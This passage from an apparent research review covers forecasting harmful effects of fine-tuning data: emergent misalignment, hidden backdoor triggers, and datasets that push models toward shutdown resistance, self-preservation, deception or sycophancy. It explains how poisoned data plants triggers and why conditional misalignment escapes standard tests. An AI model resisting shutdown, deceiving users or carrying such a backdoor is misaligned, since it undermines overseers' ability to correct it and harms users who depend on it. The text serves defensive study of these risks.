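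The team also used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was substantially more active in models trained on only 5% bad examples, even though those models scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions.

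A score of 0% can also result from asking the wrong questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned two models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The instruction made the questions resemble the training data.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers in code format |
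|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the code format when only 5% of the examples were insecure. The threshold for emergent misalignment therefore depends heavily on the test. On some questions, the misalignment rate fell as the share of bad data rose. Repeated runs with six seeds confirmed this.

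The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were harmful recipes, all for fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Later training on clean data can also hide emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it on their standard questions by training on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, but could still bring out the misalignment with cues related to code.

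In a third study, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 10% to 90% correct in four subjects. In their results, general misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers on finance, health or law were wrong, and mixing good and bad code had no effect. But in their discussion, they write that 10–25% wrong answers already increased dangerous outputs tenfold. Because of this contradiction, their thresholds are weak evidence.

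### Asking a language model to read the data

A forecaster could also predict misbehaviour from a dataset's content. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehaviour. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

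In their method, a language model reads samples of the dataset and scores how strongly they push towards a given behaviour and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often the behaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it. The team tested the method on five stronger models and on datasets not used to fit the statistical model.

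They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a case where the misbehaviour emerged gets a higher forecast than one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.80, while leading language models that answered the questions directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

In a test where misbehaviour emerged in half the cases, the method predicted the outcome correctly 69.7% of the time. In the original test cases, misbehaviour emerged about 22% of the time. If the method is equally accurate for both outcomes, then in every 1,000 such cases it would catch about 153 of the 220 bad ones and raise about 236 false alarms, so about two in five warnings would be right.

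The benchmark also measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in conversation. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the fine-tuned models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit was unclear in longer simulated conversations.

### Behaviours that nobody has named

All these methods start with a known type of misbehaviour, but harmless-looking data can have harmful effects that nobody thought to test for. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Training a model to be cooperative made it comply with harmful requests more often. Training a model to claim that it was sentient increased its tendency towards self-preservation.

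Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets with such side effects. Each has about 150 examples and produced one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

The team asked machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Many datasets produced several, so a random choice would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. However, about 67% of the datasets in this test made models resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the researchers. Resisting shutdown was also the answer in many of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct predictions.

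In practice, a forecaster has no list of eight behaviours to choose from. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to suggest four possible side effects without one, all four missed the target behaviour for 19% of the full collection.

Looking inside a fine-tuned model might reveal some of what people miss. Wang and colleagues ranked the 2.1 million features in their autoencoder by how much their activity on the training data rose after fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm-related features ranked in the top 100, even though the ranking did not use the misalignment questions. A person would still have to interpret the features, and the team did not test whether they could identify the harmful ones without knowing which behaviour to look for.

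### Can a defender work out the trigger?

A backdoor is even harder to find, because the behaviour does not appear in any test that lacks the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, an attacker cannot keep others from being able to work it out, as a secret key keeps others from producing a valid digital signature.

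Let V(x) be 1 if input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker trains a model on *m* inputs labelled by this rule, so that the model misbehaves when V(x) is 1. Now let h(x) be 1 if the finished model misbehaves on *x* and 0 if it behaves normally. If the backdoor works, *h* is an accurate classifier for the trigger rule. Its error rate is

(rate of missed triggers × share of inputs with the trigger) + (rate of false activations × share without it)

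Suppose half of the inputs contain the trigger, and the backdoor fails on 10% of those and activates on 2% of the others. The classifier *h* is then wrong on 6% of inputs. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the rule, with that error rate, from *m* labelled examples. A defender with *m* examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier. So if no feasible training procedure can learn a rule, an attacker cannot plant it this way.

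Kaneko tested both halves of the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, giving them lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93%. The hard rule used a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and neither side's models did better than guessing on new lists. The attacker's models still got 82–87% of their training examples right, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

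This limits which trigger rules a forecaster needs to worry about, but it does not identify the rule in a particular dataset. Kaneko's defender starts with examples already labelled as triggered or normal, whereas a real defender may have only a huge dataset in which a few hundred documents are poisoned and none are labelled.

A defender who has the finished model still doesn't have the missing examples. They can test any phrase to see whether it triggers the backdoor, but a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion three-token phrases.

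Kaneko also tested Piccolo, a method that searches a poisoned model for likely triggers. When the trigger consisted of one or two pieces of text, the examples this search produced were as useful as correctly labelled ones. When ten pieces of text had to appear together, most runs failed to learn the rule accurately even with 10,000 examples. The search also can't help a defender who doesn't already know which bad response to look for.

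The proof does not cover attackers who edit the model's parameters directly. Such an attacker may be able to plant a rule that the defender cannot feasibly recover.

### From a thousand queries to a million

Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in a test of 1,000 queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. For each query, they measure the probability *p* that the model gives a dangerous response. This probability is often tiny but not zero, and it varies between queries.

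They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises. Let ψ(n) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for large *n*

ψ(n) = c + k ln n

They estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten highest scores in the test. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

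−ln p(n) = A / n^k, where A = e^(−c)

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is the chance of a dangerous answer, −ln p has fallen by a third, and according to the formula it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of a dangerous answer |
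|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Small risks also accumulate over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they make a model look safer than it is.

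In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under varying instructions that set its role. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when the probability of the misaligned answer had stayed below one half throughout the test, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

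This method applies only after training, because it requires measurements from the finished model. It also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones the model will receive in use. If one real query in a million contains a backdoor trigger, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly contain none. Queries without the trigger don't show how the model responds to it, so a forecast based on them would miss the backdoor.

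### Testing suspect data in proxy runs

Before training a large model, a developer could train a small one on the suspect data and check how it behaves. Hunter and colleagues provide some support for this. The best predictor of how fine-tuning would change a model's other traits was the effect of the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, based on a description of the experiment, had a correlation of only about 0.35.

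However, much of the 0.71 correlation may reflect changes that fine-tuning causes regardless of the data. When the team predicted each trait's change from its average change in the same model's other runs, the correlation was 0.58. They also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

In further support, Ye and colleagues found that 82% of the datasets they had identified using a 1.7-billion-parameter model also produced the target behaviour in a 14-billion-parameter model. This figure measures how often a warning from the small model is right, but not how many dangerous datasets it would miss, because the team kept only datasets that had affected the small model. Such misses were a weakness of small Pythia models as predictors of memorization.

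Proxy runs were also less reliable for surprising side effects, where developers most need help. When language models could guess a dataset's target behaviour from the data, 84% of the datasets produced it in all five other models, compared with 53% when none of the language models could guess it. Chen and colleagues also found that giving forecasters the results of weaker models trained on the same data helped less than their own method of reading the data.

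A proxy run can miss a dangerous behaviour because the small model may drop a rare pattern that a larger one would keep, as Huang and colleagues found. Suspect data can also look harmless if the developer tests it without similar clean examples. The number lists in *Homeopathic Learning* would have looked harmless in such a test.

Using a random sample of the data to save money also risks missing a backdoor. A random tenth of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would contain only about 25 of them, well below the number that Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor.

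A better test would keep all the suspect examples and save money by cutting unrelated text. It would vary several things:

- **Model size.** Three or more sizes could show whether the behaviour strengthens as models grow.
- **Clean data.** The developer would train on the suspect data alone, with similar clean examples, and with the general data planned for the full run.
- **Number of suspect examples.** Repeating some of them could reveal a pattern just below its threshold.
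- **Random seed.** Some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found did not produce the same side effect when the team trained on them again.
- **Test prompts.** Some should share the subject or format of the suspect data. Measuring internal features as well might reveal a change that is too small to affect the answers.

Testing even three model sizes, three mixtures and three seeds takes 27 runs. This is practical for a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples. For pretraining, a model a tenth as large trained on a tenth of the text takes about 1% of the full run's computation, so 27 such runs would take about a quarter of the full run's computation. A developer could do this only for data they have a specific reason to suspect.

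### Missed behaviours and false alarms

Whether to use a dataset after a clean result depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *M* be the cost of missing a dangerous behaviour, *F* the cost of rejecting a harmless dataset, and *P* the probability that the dataset is dangerous. Rejecting it has the lower expected cost if

P × M > (1 − P) × F, or P > F/(F + M)

If accepting a dangerous dataset is 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the developer should reject any dataset with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

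Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspect datasets are dangerous, and a proxy test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Then 20 dangerous datasets and 855 harmless ones pass the test. A dataset that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should reject it. To justify using a dataset that passes, the test would have to catch about 83% of the dangerous ones, which would lower that chance to about 1%. None of these studies measured the detection rate for rare dangerous behaviours.

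Rejecting every suspect dataset would avoid the misses but throw away 950 harmless ones. A developer can reduce this waste by testing in stages. A false alarm in a small first test only leads to a second, larger test that can correct it, so the first test can flag anything slightly suspicious. But a dangerous dataset that passes the first test never gets a second one, so even the first test has to include similar clean data and more than one model size.
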